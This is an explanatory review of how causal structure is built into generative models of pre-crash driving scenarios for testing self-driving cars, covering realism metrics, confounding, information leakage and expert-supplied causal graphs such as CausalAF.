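# Causal structure in generative models of pre-crash driving scenarios, and whether it makes the scenarios more realistic

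## Pre-crash scenarios, the models that generate them and the causal terms used

A pre-crash scenario consists of the road users, the road layout and the movements in the seconds before a crash or near-crash. Developers of self-driving systems simulate these scenarios to find out whether the vehicle under test, called the ego vehicle, avoids the collision. Experts can write scenarios by hand, or developers can use a scenario generator, a model that produces the starting positions or movements of the road users. Most generators learn from driving logs, which are recordings of real traffic made without trying to change what road users did. Such a generator can reproduce how traffic looks without capturing what makes a driver brake, so some researchers build knowledge of cause and effect into the model. They disagree about how to do this and about whether it makes the scenarios more realistic.

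### Why testing needs simulated crashes

Kalra and Paddock showed in 2016 that proving an automated vehicle's safety statistically by driving it on public roads would be impractical in both cost and time (cited in Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). From 2017 the field turned to scenario-based testing, in which engineers select representative and dangerous situations and test the vehicle in them instead of waiting for them to occur.

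Driving logs contain few dangerous situations to select from, a shortage researchers call the "curse of rarity". One example is the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection from the self-driving company Waymo. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that the dataset's scenarios come from 103,354 segments of 20 seconds each, or about 570 hours of traffic, and include few of the close calls and crashes that real driving produces. In a sample of 5,000 training scenarios, Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, found a collision in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories and judged nearly all of these collisions to be labelling errors, because the dataset records ordinary driving. A generator trained on such data has almost no real crashes to learn from, so its output for the last second before impact is largely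 extrapolation.

### One case: a pedestrian behind a parked van

Safety agencies classify crashes by what happened just before them. *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019) defines 36 pre-crash scenarios for cars, vans and light trucks in the United States. Each scenario describes the vehicles' movements and the critical event that made the crash imminent. The scenarios fall into nine groups, including rear-end, lane change, crossing paths and pedestrian.

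If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and is hit by a car, the crash belongs to the pedestrian group. The *2024 FARS/CRSS Coding Manual for Pedestrian Bicyclist Crash Typing* (2026), the guide for crash coders at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has a narrower type for it, type 742 or "Dart-Out", in which the pedestrian walked or ran into the road and something blocked the driver's view until "an instant before impact". Coders may use this type only if the crash file documents an obstruction, such as a parked vehicle, a building or vegetation. If the pedestrian ran out and the file documents no obstruction, the crash is a "Dash", type 741. Two crashes with the same paths and speeds can therefore be coded as different types because of what the driver could see.

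The closest European class comes from a test-track procedure. The *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, defines "Car-to-Pedestrian Nearside Child Obstructed" as a scenario in which a child runs out from behind an obstruction on the kerb side and the front of the car strikes the child if the car does not brake. This is narrower than the American type, which also covers an adult who walks out.

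In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues found that crashes in which car and pedestrian cross on straight paths make up 52–69% of car-to-pedestrian crashes in their German and Swedish data, and 63–82% of the deaths. They also examined 140 of these crossing crashes in depth. Something blocked the view wholly or partly in 67 of them, including a moving or temporarily stopped vehicle in 32 and a parked one in 12. These cases were not a random sample, so the counts are only a rough guide to how often each obstruction occurs. Drivers had little time to brake, or used little of it. In 321 reconstructed German crashes with a pedestrian coming from the right, the cars averaged 37.4 km/h two seconds before impact and still 33.2 km/h at impact.

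### How the generators work

An autoregressive model builds a scenario one time step at a time. It computes a probability distribution over the next positions of all road users from the map and their positions so far, draws a sample, adds it to the history and repeats. The probability of a whole scenario is the product $\prod_t p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ denotes the positions at step $t$. Many of these models are transformers. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers as neural networks that weigh how relevant each part of the input is to each part of the output.

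A normalizing flow draws random numbers from a simple distribution, usually a bell curve, and turns them into trajectories through a chain of invertible functions. A developer can therefore also run the chain backwards, from a recorded trajectory $x$ to the random input $z$ that would have produced it. This gives the recording's exact probability density under the model, $p(x) = p(z)\,|\det(\partial z/\partial x)|$, which most other generators can only approximate.

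A variational autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses a recorded scene into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which reconstructs the scene from that list. Training also keeps the lists in a smooth, compact space, so that a list drawn at random from it decodes into a plausible new scene. Nearby lists decode into similar scenes, and a developer can search the space for a scene that ends in a crash.

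A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that has been gradually added to recorded scenes. To generate a new scene, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. It can generate the paths of all road users together. Developers can also steer each step towards a goal, such as a collision between two particular vehicles, a technique known as guidance.

Any of these models can run in open loop or in closed loop. An open-loop generator computes the whole future from the opening seconds alone. If the ego vehicle then brakes for the pedestrian, the car behind it continues on the path the generator had already fixed, and may drive into it. In closed-loop simulation, every road user's next move depends on what the others have just done, so the car behind can brake too. Montali and colleagues require an update ten times a second. They also require the model of the surrounding traffic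 to be separate from the model that drives the ego vehicle, so that a tester could substitute new driving software.

Replaying a driving log around the ego vehicle has the same defect as open-loop generation. Montali and colleagues point out that replayed road users never deviate from their recorded route, which makes them look far more aggressive than real people. Simple rule-based drivers, by contrast, give way too readily. More frequent updates don't fix a model trained open-loop either. When the team updated one such model ten times a second instead of twice, its realism score fell from 0.575 to 0.338.

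### Causes in the parked-van case

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. In the parked van example, the graph is a chain with three arrows: the van blocks the view and makes the driver see the pedestrian late, seeing the pedestrian late makes the driver brake late, and braking late makes the car hit the pedestrian. No arrow runs directly from the van to the braking, because the van would not affect when the driver braked if the driver could see over it.

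A structural causal model adds a rule for each variable that computes it from its direct causes and random noise. In an invented example, the car travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and the driver can see the pedestrian from 12 metres away with the van in place, or from 30 metres without it. The driver's reaction time $R$ is the noise, since it varies from driver to driver. If $D$ is the distance at which the pedestrian comes into view, the distance left when braking starts is $D - 10R$. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 7 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian if less than that remains. With the van there, a driver who reacts in one second has 2 metres left and hits the pedestrian at about 31 km/h. Without the van, the same driver would have 20 metres left and would stop in time.

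An intervention, written do(X), sets a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happened to take. Here do(no van) means towing the van away and leaving everything else as it was. Looking up streets where no van happened to be parked can't replace this intervention because of confounders. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them vary together. A busy shopping street attracts both delivery vans and pedestrians who cross the road, so vans and collisions would go together in the records even if no van ever blocked a view. Streets without vans are quieter, so a comparison based on them would count harm caused by the number of people crossing as an effect of the van.

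A counterfactual describes what would have happened in one recorded scene had something been different. To calculate it, one infers the noise from the recording, changes the variable of interest, and recomputes everything downstream. If the recording shows that the driver reacted in one second, then without the van this driver would have stopped in time. But a driver who took two and a half seconds would have had only 5 metres left to brake and would have hit the pedestrian anyway, so towing the van away lowers the collision rate across all drivers without bringing it to zero.

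### How researchers score generated scenarios

Displacement error is the distance between a generated path and the recorded one at a given time step. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean over all time steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the error at the last step. Because a generator usually produces several futures, many papers report only the lowest error among them, written minADE or minFDE.

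The off-road rate is the share of generated road users that leave the drivable area. The collision rate is the share of generated scenarios that contain a collision, although papers differ on which pairs of road users count. A generator of ordinary traffic should produce almost no collisions, but one meant to produce crashes should produce many. Researchers measure near misses by time-to-collision, the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present motion. In the example above, it is 1.2 seconds when the pedestrian comes into view.

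The most widely used combined score is the realism meta-metric of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public contest that began in 2023. Waymo holds no formal contest in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page. Entrants receive one second of recorded traffic and a map, and submit 32 versions of the next eight seconds. For each measured quantity, such as speed, the scoring program builds a histogram from the 32 versions and uses it to estimate the probability of the recorded value. If half of the simulated speeds fall in the same bin as the recorded speed, that speed scores 0.5. The final score is a weighted average over all the quantities.

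Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, which describes the 2025 version, sorts the quantities into three groups:

- Motion: speed and acceleration, both along the path and in turning.
- Interaction: collisions, distance to the nearest object, and time-to-collision for vehicles.
- Map: leaving the drivable area, distance to the road edge, and running a red light.

The weights are a matter of choice. In 2023, collisions and road departures each counted twice as much as any other quantity. In the version that Cornelisse analysed, each makes up 25% of the score, and the whole motion group makes up 20%. Waymo's *Scenario Generation* page describes a companion contest that uses the same three groups but gives entrants only the ego vehicle's history and the number and types of other road users, so entrants must also generate those road users' starting positions.

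### Three meanings of "realistic"

In the simplest sense, a scenario is realistic if it resembles recorded traffic, and displacement error measures this. But a driver who meets a pedestrian may reasonably brake hard, brake gently or swerve, and the log contains only one of these responses. A generator that produces one of the others receives a large error for realistic behaviour.

In Waymo's statistical sense, a simulator is realistic if its traffic has the same distribution of speeds, gaps and manoeuvres as real traffic. The meta-metric estimates how close it comes. Generators can rank differently under the two senses. In the results of Montali and colleagues, the winning entry of 2023 scored 0.645 on the meta-metric with an average displacement error of 3.9 metres, while a rival entry had a lower score, 0.608, but a smaller error, 2.1 metres.

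Safety testing also needs causal validity, which means that simulated road users respond to a changed event as real ones would. If a tester removes the van, the simulated driver should brake earlier, by about as much as a real driver would. Repainting the van should not change the driver's response. Driving logs can't be used to check this directly because, as Waymo notes, they contain only one future for each history. A log never shows the same street, driver and pedestrian again without the van. A generator could closely match the statistics of recorded traffic and still produce the wrong response when the van is removed.

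Researchers hold four views on how to obtain scenarios with this property. The first is that people should supply the causal structure from what they know about traffic and crashes. The second is that a model should infer who affects whom in each recorded scene, so that a tester can change one road user and see what happens as a result. The third is that generators should model how human drivers come to crash, for instance by looking away or reacting late. The fourth is that better data and training will produce the right responses without a causal graph.

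## Why models trained on driving logs miss cause and effect

A model trained on driving logs learns which events tend to occur together. The logs are a poor guide to how drivers would respond if a tester changed the scenario, because the reasons a recorded driver acted often influenced everyone else in the scene too. As a result, the model can make large errors in predicting those responses even if it fits the logs perfectly.

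### A worked example: the pedestrian who steps out

In this invented example, cars approach pedestrians who want to cross the road. Half of the drivers have already decided to yield. Pedestrians watch the cars first, so they step out with probability 0.9 if the driver is yielding and 0.1 if not. Yielding drivers brake with probability 0.95. The other drivers brake with probability 0.4 when someone steps out.

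Suppose a log contains 2,000 of these encounters. In 1,000 of them the driver is yielding, so 900 pedestrians step out and 855 of the drivers they meet brake. In the other 1,000, only 100 pedestrians step out, and 40 drivers brake. The log therefore contains 1,000 pedestrians who stepped out and 895 drivers who braked for them:

$$P(\text{brake}\mid\text{steps out}) = 0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.895$$

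Now a tester makes a pedestrian step out in front of every car. This is the intervention do(steps out), and it has no effect on how many drivers had decided to yield, which is still half:

$$P(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{steps out})) = 0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.675$$

The two calculations use the same braking rate for each kind of driver and differ only in the mix of drivers. Conditioning on the log uses the drivers that pedestrians chose to step out in front of, 90% of whom were yielding, while the intervention uses the mix on the road. A generator that conditions on the log will show drivers failing to brake in 10.5% of cases instead of the true 32.5%, so it underrepresents the failures that pre-crash testing is meant to find.

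A larger log would not correct the error, because two million encounters would give the same 0.895, only more precisely. If the log also recorded who was yielding, a model could correct the error by learning the two braking probabilities separately and combining them in equal parts. Real logs contain some of this information, since a car's track shows when it is already slowing down, so a real generator would probably make a smaller error than the one in the example. But recorded positions can't show that a driver has seen the pedestrian and not yet lifted off the accelerator, and researchers disagree about whether logs can ever identify the right response.

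Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, study video world models, which generate what a car's camera would film if the car drove differently. They explain that, in general, conditioning on a new ego action gives the same prediction as intervening only if the logged action carried no information about the world beyond what the earlier frames already show. Even then, the prediction is not a counterfactual about the recorded scene. In one of their cases, a red car emerges from a side street shortly after the model takes over from the recording. Given the earlier frames and an instruction to accelerate, the model generates a plausible street without the red car, because nothing in those frames indicates that it is coming. The team could check this only in the CARLA simulator, where they could rerun the same world with a different ego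 action.

### Imposed actions taken as evidence

In the pedestrian example, the model treats a step into the road as a sign that the driver was yielding. That inference was sound for the log, where pedestrians chose when to step out, but it fails when a tester makes that choice for them.

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analyse this error in its simplest form. One box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from recordings of the expert that don't include this knowledge. Because the opened box always contains the prize in the recordings, the model picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, since the model treats its own action as evidence about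 the world. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention. If $\theta$ is the box that holds the prize and $a$ is the box chosen, then $P(\theta\mid do(a)) = P(\theta)$, so choosing a box should not change the probability the model assigns to each possible location of the prize.

The delusion can also build up over time. In a second experiment, the expert plays a slot machine with five arms and pulls the best one 60% of the time. That arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The paper shows three 20-round runs for each imitation method. When the model conditioned on its past choices, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, because each pull raised its estimated probability that an expert would pull that arm again. When it treated its past choices as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

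A closed-loop traffic generator is in a similar position because it adds its own output to the history at every step. In a log, a driver who holds speed towards a junction often does so because the view is clear. If the generator randomly draws "hold speed" for a simulated driver, the history starts to resemble that of a driver with a clear view. This makes "hold speed" more likely at the next step, even though the random draw was not evidence of a clear view.

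Models make this error easily because driving data leave out many of the drivers' reasons. Most traffic simulators learn from boxes representing road users and lines representing lanes, which other software has extracted from sensor recordings. Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026), in *AutoWorld*, give the example of a driver who slows near a blind intersection. The driver is responding to the shape of the surroundings, which the boxes don't encode, so a model trained on them learns that cars slow down there but not why. The parked van from the dart-out crash poses the same difficulty. It matters because it blocks the view, but the data give only its position and size, and the model has to infer from these what the van hides.

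Ortega and colleagues have a training method that avoids the delusion, but it needs more than recordings. The model acts, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what the right action would have been at that point. The less probability the model gave to the expert's action, the more training penalises it. A recording can't replace the expert, because once the model does something the recorded driver did not do, the rest of the recording no longer matches the situation. Switching to another recording that starts with the model's choice doesn't work either, because the hidden fact may have been different there. Ortega and colleagues stress that this would be true even if the dataset contained every possible sequence of events, and conclude that one has to add assumptions about the hidden causes.

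Their examples are toy problems, though, and they point out that the delusion does little harm when the observations reveal the hidden fact. The data omit few of the reasons behind a driver's actions when following another car on an otherwise empty motorway, but many more at an unsignalled crossing, where people use eye contact and small changes of speed to settle who goes first.

### Reacting to what has not happened yet

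A model can also use what another road user is about to do, which no driver could know. This began as a deliberate design. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) wanted self-driving software to predict the answer to "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" They gave a model the whole recorded future of one vehicle and trained it to predict the paths of the others. The extra input reduced the prediction error by about 10%, from 3.49 to 3.14 metres.

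In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) argued that a model of this kind makes a different prediction from the one the software needs. In their example, a robot car plans to force its way into a roundabout in front of a human driver. The model predicts how the human would behave if told of the plan in advance. But the human sees only what the robot car has done so far and, having the right of way, may well keep going.

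To measure the difference, they simulated two cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human's car was travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5, so the robot car would normally have given way. Instead, it accelerated hard. According to the conditional distribution, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. When the team ran the manoeuvre over 10,000 simulated trials, the human sometimes did not yield, and otherwise began to brake much later than the conditional distribution indicated.

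The reason is visible in the formulas. Write $h_t$ and $r_t$ for the states of the human's car and the robot car at step $t$. In ordinary traffic both drivers respond to the past, so the log reflects two rules, one for each car. If the robot car follows a fixed plan whatever happens, its rule no longer applies, and only the human's is left:

$$p(h_{1:T}\mid do(r_{1:T})) = \prod_t p(h_t\mid h_{<t}, r_{<t})$$

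Conditioning on the same path keeps both rules:

$$p(h_{1:T}\mid r_{1:T}) \propto \prod_t p(h_t\mid h_{<t}, r_{<t})\; p(r_t\mid h_{<t}, r_{<t})$$

The additional factor is the probability that an ordinary driver in the robot car's place would have driven this way, given what the human was doing. Few drivers accelerate towards a car that is not giving way, so the factor gives most of the weight to futures in which the human yields before the robot car has done anything to cause it.

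Tang and colleagues then looked for this effect in Trajectron++, a prediction model from 2020, on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They divided the ego vehicle's recorded six-second future into three two-second parts. They used Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit among inputs, to measure how much each part improved the prediction of other road users' first two seconds. The second and third parts come after those two seconds, so they should contribute nothing, but each contributed about a third as much as the first part. When the team blocked the channel that gave the model the whole future at once, the contribution of the later parts fell to zero.

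These contributions were tiny, about 5 millimetres of average displacement error each, but they varied widely from scene to scene. Most recorded traffic involves little interaction, and Tang and colleagues expect the bias to matter in the small share of scenes that involve a lot. They also found that the fault can improve a model's results on ordinary accuracy measures. The leaking version improved a likelihood-based score by 13.4% over a model given no information about the ego vehicle's future, while the repaired version improved it by only 4.8%. Displacement errors hardly differed between the leaking and repaired versions. Tang and colleagues recommend excluding a model from any ranking if later parts of the ego vehicle's path contribute noticeably to earlier predictions.

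Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), in *MotionLM*, also found that leaking future information made predictions more accurate, this time in one of Waymo's own models. MotionLM predicts the movements of several road users in half-second steps, each based only on earlier steps. The team fixed one road user's path and predicted another's, either revealing the fixed path step by step or exposing all of it from the start. They scored the results by soft mAP, which is high when the model gives high probability to a path close to the recorded one. Revealing the path step by step raised the score by 3.7% over a prediction that ignored the other road user. Exposing the whole path, the less causal method, raised it by 8.2%.

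Seff and colleagues explain that the higher score comes largely from predictions that would make no sense as reactions. Suppose a self-driving car is stopped behind another car, and its software is evaluating a plan to move forward into the space the front car occupies. In the logs, whenever the rear car moves forward, the front car has moved too. A model given the whole plan therefore predicts that the front car will drive off, which makes the plan look safe. In reality, the rear car can move because the front car has left. If the self-driving car went first, it would hit the front car.

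A model can follow the order of events without being causal. Seff and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not claim to model causal relationships. In the pedestrian example, the step into the road comes before the braking and no future information is used, yet conditioning on the log gives 89.5% instead of the correct 67.5%.

The prediction models in these studies are several years old, but scenario generators have a corresponding fault. A diffusion model that generates all paths together can adjust one driver's motion in the first second to fit another driver's motion in the sixth. *Rolling Ahead Diffusion for Traffic Scene Simulation* (2025) reports that traffic from such a model does not respond when the ego vehicle leaves the path generated for it, unless the simulator regenerates the traffic as the scene unfolds.

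Methods that search for crashes can also produce road users who react to events before they happen. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) notes that this can happen when a method optimises a whole scenario at once. A test is useless if, for example, the simulated driver swerves before the pedestrian has moved.

*CaFe* (2026) studies generators that take instructions for particular road users. Other road users should respond to an instruction only once they can see the resulting movement. When the generator broadcast the instructions to the whole scene, they affected 82.7% of nearby road users who had no instructions of their own. When each road user received only its own instructions but the model could still access the others' planned movements, the figure was 26.7%. Blocking this access reduced it to 0.0%. The realism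 score was 0.7631 for the version that blocked access and 0.7628 for a version that leaked information about the instructions, so the score did not detect the leak.

### The separation rule

In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, the separate models for the ego vehicle and the other traffic may use only the past, which rules out leaked futures. Montali and colleagues write this as

$$q(o_t\mid o_{<t}) = \pi(o_t^{\text{ego}}\mid o_{<t})\; q(o_t^{\text{others}}\mid o_{<t})$$

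where $o_t$ is the observed state of the scene at step $t$, $\pi$ is the model that drives the ego vehicle and $q(o_t^{\text{others}}\mid o_{<t})$ is the traffic simulator. An open-loop program is invalid, even if it uses a separate model for each road user.

Under the rule, a simulated driver can't brake for something the ego vehicle hasn't done yet. The rule doesn't address hidden reasons for actions, since a model can follow it exactly and still wrongly treat an imposed action as evidence of those reasons. Entrants also run the simulations themselves, and the organisers judge compliance from their reports.

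The formula separates the ego vehicle from the traffic, but the entrant supplies both parts. During training, the two can adapt to each other, so that the traffic behaves well only when the ego vehicle drives as the same model would have driven it.

### Attention to irrelevant road users

A model may also respond to road users who have no influence on the driver. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Causal Agents*, using the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Five people watched each 20-second scene and marked every road user who influenced the self-driving car that recorded it. The team counted a road user as causal if at least one person marked them. On average, only 13% of road users were causal, and their average distance from the car was 28 metres, compared with 49 metres for all road users.

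The team then deleted all the road users that had no influence on the car and used several models to predict where the car would go. The predictions should not have changed, but their error changed by 25–38% of its original size, depending on the model. The change was small in most scenes, but in a long tail of them it was more than a metre, and sometimes as much as 8 metres. The average error hid much of this because increases and decreases partly cancelled out. For one of the models, MultiPath++, the prediction became more accurate in 43% of scenes, so the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, although the typical change in either direction was 0.141 metres.

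When the team removed equal numbers of causal and non-causal road users, removing the causal ones changed the error almost three times as much, so the models' predictions did depend at least partly on which road users were relevant. Deleting some 87% of the road users, as the test does, leaves unusually empty scenes that were rare in training, and this could account for part of the effect. The labels also depend on judgement, since 24% of the causal road users were marked by only one of the five people.

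Roelofs and colleagues suggest several explanations besides the empty scenes. A model may have learned accidental patterns, such as ones involving the number of cars in a distant car park. It may also use other vehicles to work out where the road goes, even though it has a map. In some examples, the predicted path broke the rules of the road once the surrounding vehicles were removed.

Training on more data reduced the sensitivity, and so did deleting stationary road users at random during training, which cut the average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres. Deleting them could cause problems in pre-crash scenarios, because a model that has learned to ignore parked vehicles may also ignore a parked van that hides a pedestrian. Roelofs and colleagues caution that some stationary road users are causal.

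### What happens when the model loses control of the ego vehicle

Roelofs and colleagues tested models from 2022 or earlier that predicted the path of a single car. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) applied the causal labels to models that simulate whole scenes. They ran 4,393 Waymo scenes in two versions, one in which the model controlled every road user and one in which the ego vehicle followed its recorded path and the model controlled the rest.

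In one scene, when the model TrafficBots V1.5 controls every road user, the ego vehicle drives through an intersection without slowing down. In the recording, it stopped when the light turned yellow. When the ego vehicle follows the recording and stops, the simulated car behind does not react and hits it. A driving system trained in this simulator would learn that stopping at a yellow light leads to a collision.

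To see how common such failures were, the team compared the realism meta-metric between the two versions, excluding the ego vehicle from the score. The score shifted by 0.025 on average for the road users that the Waymo challenge normally evaluates, and by 0.042, or 68% more, for those with a causal link to the ego vehicle. The simulation was therefore less stable for the road users who matter most in a test of the ego vehicle.

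The team also counted "confused" scenes, in which the simulation's realism fell by more than 0.05 once the ego vehicle followed its recording. This threshold was the gap between TrafficBots V1.5 and the leading entry on Waymo's leaderboard at the time. The team counted a scene if the fall appeared either in the score that included the ego vehicle or in the one that left it out, because only the first reflects collisions with the ego vehicle. By this measure, 16.7% of scenes were confused. The share rose to 24.8% when the team scored the causal road users as well as the standard ones, and to 29.5% with a lower threshold of 0.035.

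Schofield and colleagues then compared three models on the standard road users and tried a fix they call control dropout. During training, each road user has a 10% chance of following its recorded path instead of the model's output, so the model trains with traffic it does not control.

| Model | Realism meta-metric | Share of scenes confused |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| TrafficBots V1.5 with control dropout | 0.655 | 7.2% |
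| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

Control dropout more than halved the share of confused scenes and reduced the average shift in realism from 0.025 to 0.007. The ordinary realism score fell slightly, so a developer who looked only at that score would have seen no reason to adopt the change. GUMP was more realistic than TrafficBots V1.5 but more than twice as likely to be confused. SMART was almost unaffected. Schofield and colleagues attribute this to its training, in which the history came from the logs at every step rather than from the model's own output, so SMART never learned to rely on controlling everyone.

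This test is easy, however, because the ego vehicle only repeated what it did in the recording, and the recorded traffic had already responded to that. A model can pass by staying close to the log, even if it can't respond to anything new.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage in *ReactSim-Bench*. In 2,636 scenes from another public dataset, nuPlan, they made the ego vehicle depart from the log, for example by driving faster or slower, changing lanes or turning a different way. They selected paths that would force the surrounding traffic to respond, and people checked each case to make sure that the traffic could avoid the conflict by driving reasonably. When the traffic simply replayed the log, it collided with the ego vehicle in 83% of the scenes.

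The team counted how many surrounding vehicles per scene were at fault in a collision with the ego vehicle. The figure was 0.98 for log replay and about 0.14 for SMART and two newer models built in the same way, CATK and TrajTok, so these models had learned a good deal about reacting. When SMART also controlled the ego vehicle, its figure was 0.0125, about eleven times lower. Part of that gap arises because the ego paths imposed in the other runs were chosen to cause conflict, while a model that controls every vehicle can avoid creating any. Even so, SMART produced about one avoidable collision in every seven scenes when the ego path was imposed.

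In one scene, the ego vehicle joins a main road from a ramp earlier than it did in the log, and the car behind should give way. Under TrajTok, that car brakes in time. Under CATK, it brakes too little and hits the ego vehicle. Under CTG, an older diffusion model, it drives much as it did in the log and also collides. Across the benchmark, closeness to the log was a poor predictor of such failures. CTG had a smaller displacement error than MTR, a motion prediction model, but four times as many collisions with the ego vehicle.

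Updating the simulation more often than once a second generally helped, because the model got information about the ego vehicle's actual behavior sooner. But in some models, frequent updates also let small errors accumulate.

*ReactSim-Bench* counts collisions but does not compare simulated responses with those of real drivers, who also sometimes fail to react. In the pedestrian example, a simulator whose drivers always braked would have no collisions, but it would be wrong about the 32.5% of real drivers who would not have braked.

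## First view: people should supply the causal structure

Supporters of this view argue that a generator does not have to discover what people already know. Any driver can explain why a parked van makes a crossing dangerous, but a model would have to infer it from the few crashes in its training data. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *CausalAF*, using the same example. They write that self-driving cars might need millions of hours on the road to record such a scene, and that a conventional generator would tend to memorise where the objects stood without learning why their positions mattered.

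Experiments can't easily fill the gap. Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, point out that nobody can justify putting black ice on a public road to measure its effect. Results from test tracks and simulators apply to real traffic only if the same causes operate in both. Koopmann and colleagues compare expert knowledge to driving lessons, in which a pupil learns that a wet road reduces grip and can then apply this to unfamiliar roads.

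A causal graph also narrows the search for dangerous scenes. If a street contains ten objects and only three can contribute to the crash, a generator that ignores the other seven has far fewer combinations to try.

### How CausalAF builds a scene

CausalAF uses two graphs. Experts draw a causal graph for a type of crash, and the generator produces a "behavioural graph" of one particular scene. In the behavioural graph, nodes are objects, such as the ego vehicle, another vehicle, a pedestrian or something stationary, and arrows are actions. An arrow from a car to a pedestrian means the car moves towards the pedestrian. An arrow from a car to itself means the car does something unrelated to anyone else, such as driving straight. Each arrow also has numbers for position, velocity, acceleration and size.

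The generator is an autoregressive flow, which combines two of the designs described earlier. It starts with an empty behavioural graph and adds one object at a time. For each new entry, a neural network computes a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ from the graph so far. The generator then draws a random number $\epsilon$ from a bell curve and sets the entry to $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$. Like any normalizing flow, it gives each scene's exact probability.

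Two masks make the generator follow the causal graph. The order mask puts causes before effects by setting the probability of an object type to zero until all of that type's causes are in the scene. When the generator then generates an object's position and motion, the visibility mask hides from the network every earlier object that is not a direct cause of the new one.

A simulator then plays the finished scene. The reward is 1 if the ego vehicle came within a set distance of another object and 0 otherwise. The distance is 20 units, in a simulator where a car is 40 units long. Because the team could not compute how a small change in the scene would change this reward, they used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992 that estimates the direction of improvement from samples:

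$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}[L] = \mathbb{E}\big[L(\tau)\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(B\mid C)\big]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the network's weights, $C$ for the causal graph, $B$ for the behavioural graph, $\tau$ for the simulated scene and $L$ for the reward. A scene with a near-contact shifts the weights so that similar scenes become more probable, and a scene without one has no effect on them. If near-contacts are rare at first, most early samples have no effect, so a narrower search should help. Training uses no recorded traffic, and the team did not measure realism.

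### The pedestrian scene, node by node

In the causal graph for the pedestrian scene, an arrow runs from a parked vehicle to the ego vehicle, because the parked vehicle blocks its view. Arrows from the ego vehicle and the pedestrian lead to the collision. The scene also contains an irrelevant vehicle with no arrows. The generator might build the scene in this order:

1. The order mask allows the parked vehicle, the pedestrian and the irrelevant vehicle, since none of them has a cause in the graph. It rules out the ego vehicle for now. The generator draws the parked vehicle and places it at the roadside.
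2. The generator draws the pedestrian. The visibility mask hides the parked vehicle while the network sets the pedestrian's position and motion.
3. The generator adds the irrelevant vehicle, again without access to the other objects.
4. The generator adds the ego vehicle, which became available after step 1. The network can see the parked vehicle but not the pedestrian or the irrelevant vehicle.
5. The simulator runs the scene and returns the reward. The collision is an outcome, so the generator never draws it.

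Write $S$ for the parked vehicle, $P$ for the pedestrian, $I$ for the irrelevant vehicle and $A$ for the ego vehicle. With the masks, the probability of the scene is

$$p(S)\;p(P)\;p(I)\;p(A\mid S)$$

Without independence assumptions, the joint distribution would factor as $p(S)\,p(P\mid S)\,p(I\mid S,P)\,p(A\mid S,P,I)$, and the network would have to learn by trial and error that most of these dependencies are useless.

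With the shorter formula, the network places the ego vehicle without information about the pedestrian, so it can't adjust the car's starting point for a pedestrian who steps out further down the road. It has to learn ranges of positions that lead to a near-contact in most combinations. Ding and colleagues found that positions and velocities varied about as much with the graph as without it. Their comparison covered variety within one type of crash, not types that the experts left out.

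The arrow from the parked vehicle to the ego vehicle also represents less in the generator than in the expert's explanation, since it only lets the ego vehicle's position depend on the parked vehicle's position. The late braking comes from a fixed rule in the simulator that slows the ego vehicle when its radar detects an obstacle ahead. If a tester removed the parked vehicle, that rule, rather than anything the generator had learned, would make the ego vehicle brake earlier. In a real test, the driving software would replace the rule. Causal validity would then depend on how the other road users respond, and in this graph nothing influences the pedestrian.

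### A theorem about wrong graphs

Ding and colleagues also offer a theorem about what happens when the experts' graph contains errors. It compares two imperfect graphs. One is closer to the true graph, meaning that fewer of its arrows differ, and the other is the same graph with one further arrow that should not be there. According to the theorem, once training has converged, the generator produces near-contacts most often with the true graph and least often with the graph that has the extra arrow. In the notation of the appendix, with $G^*$ as the true graph, $G_1$ as the closer one and $G_2$ as the one with the extra arrow:

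$$p(D<\epsilon\mid G_2) < p(D<\epsilon\mid G_1) < p(D<\epsilon\mid G^*)$$

where $D$ is the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and another object, and $\epsilon$ is now the threshold for a near-contact.

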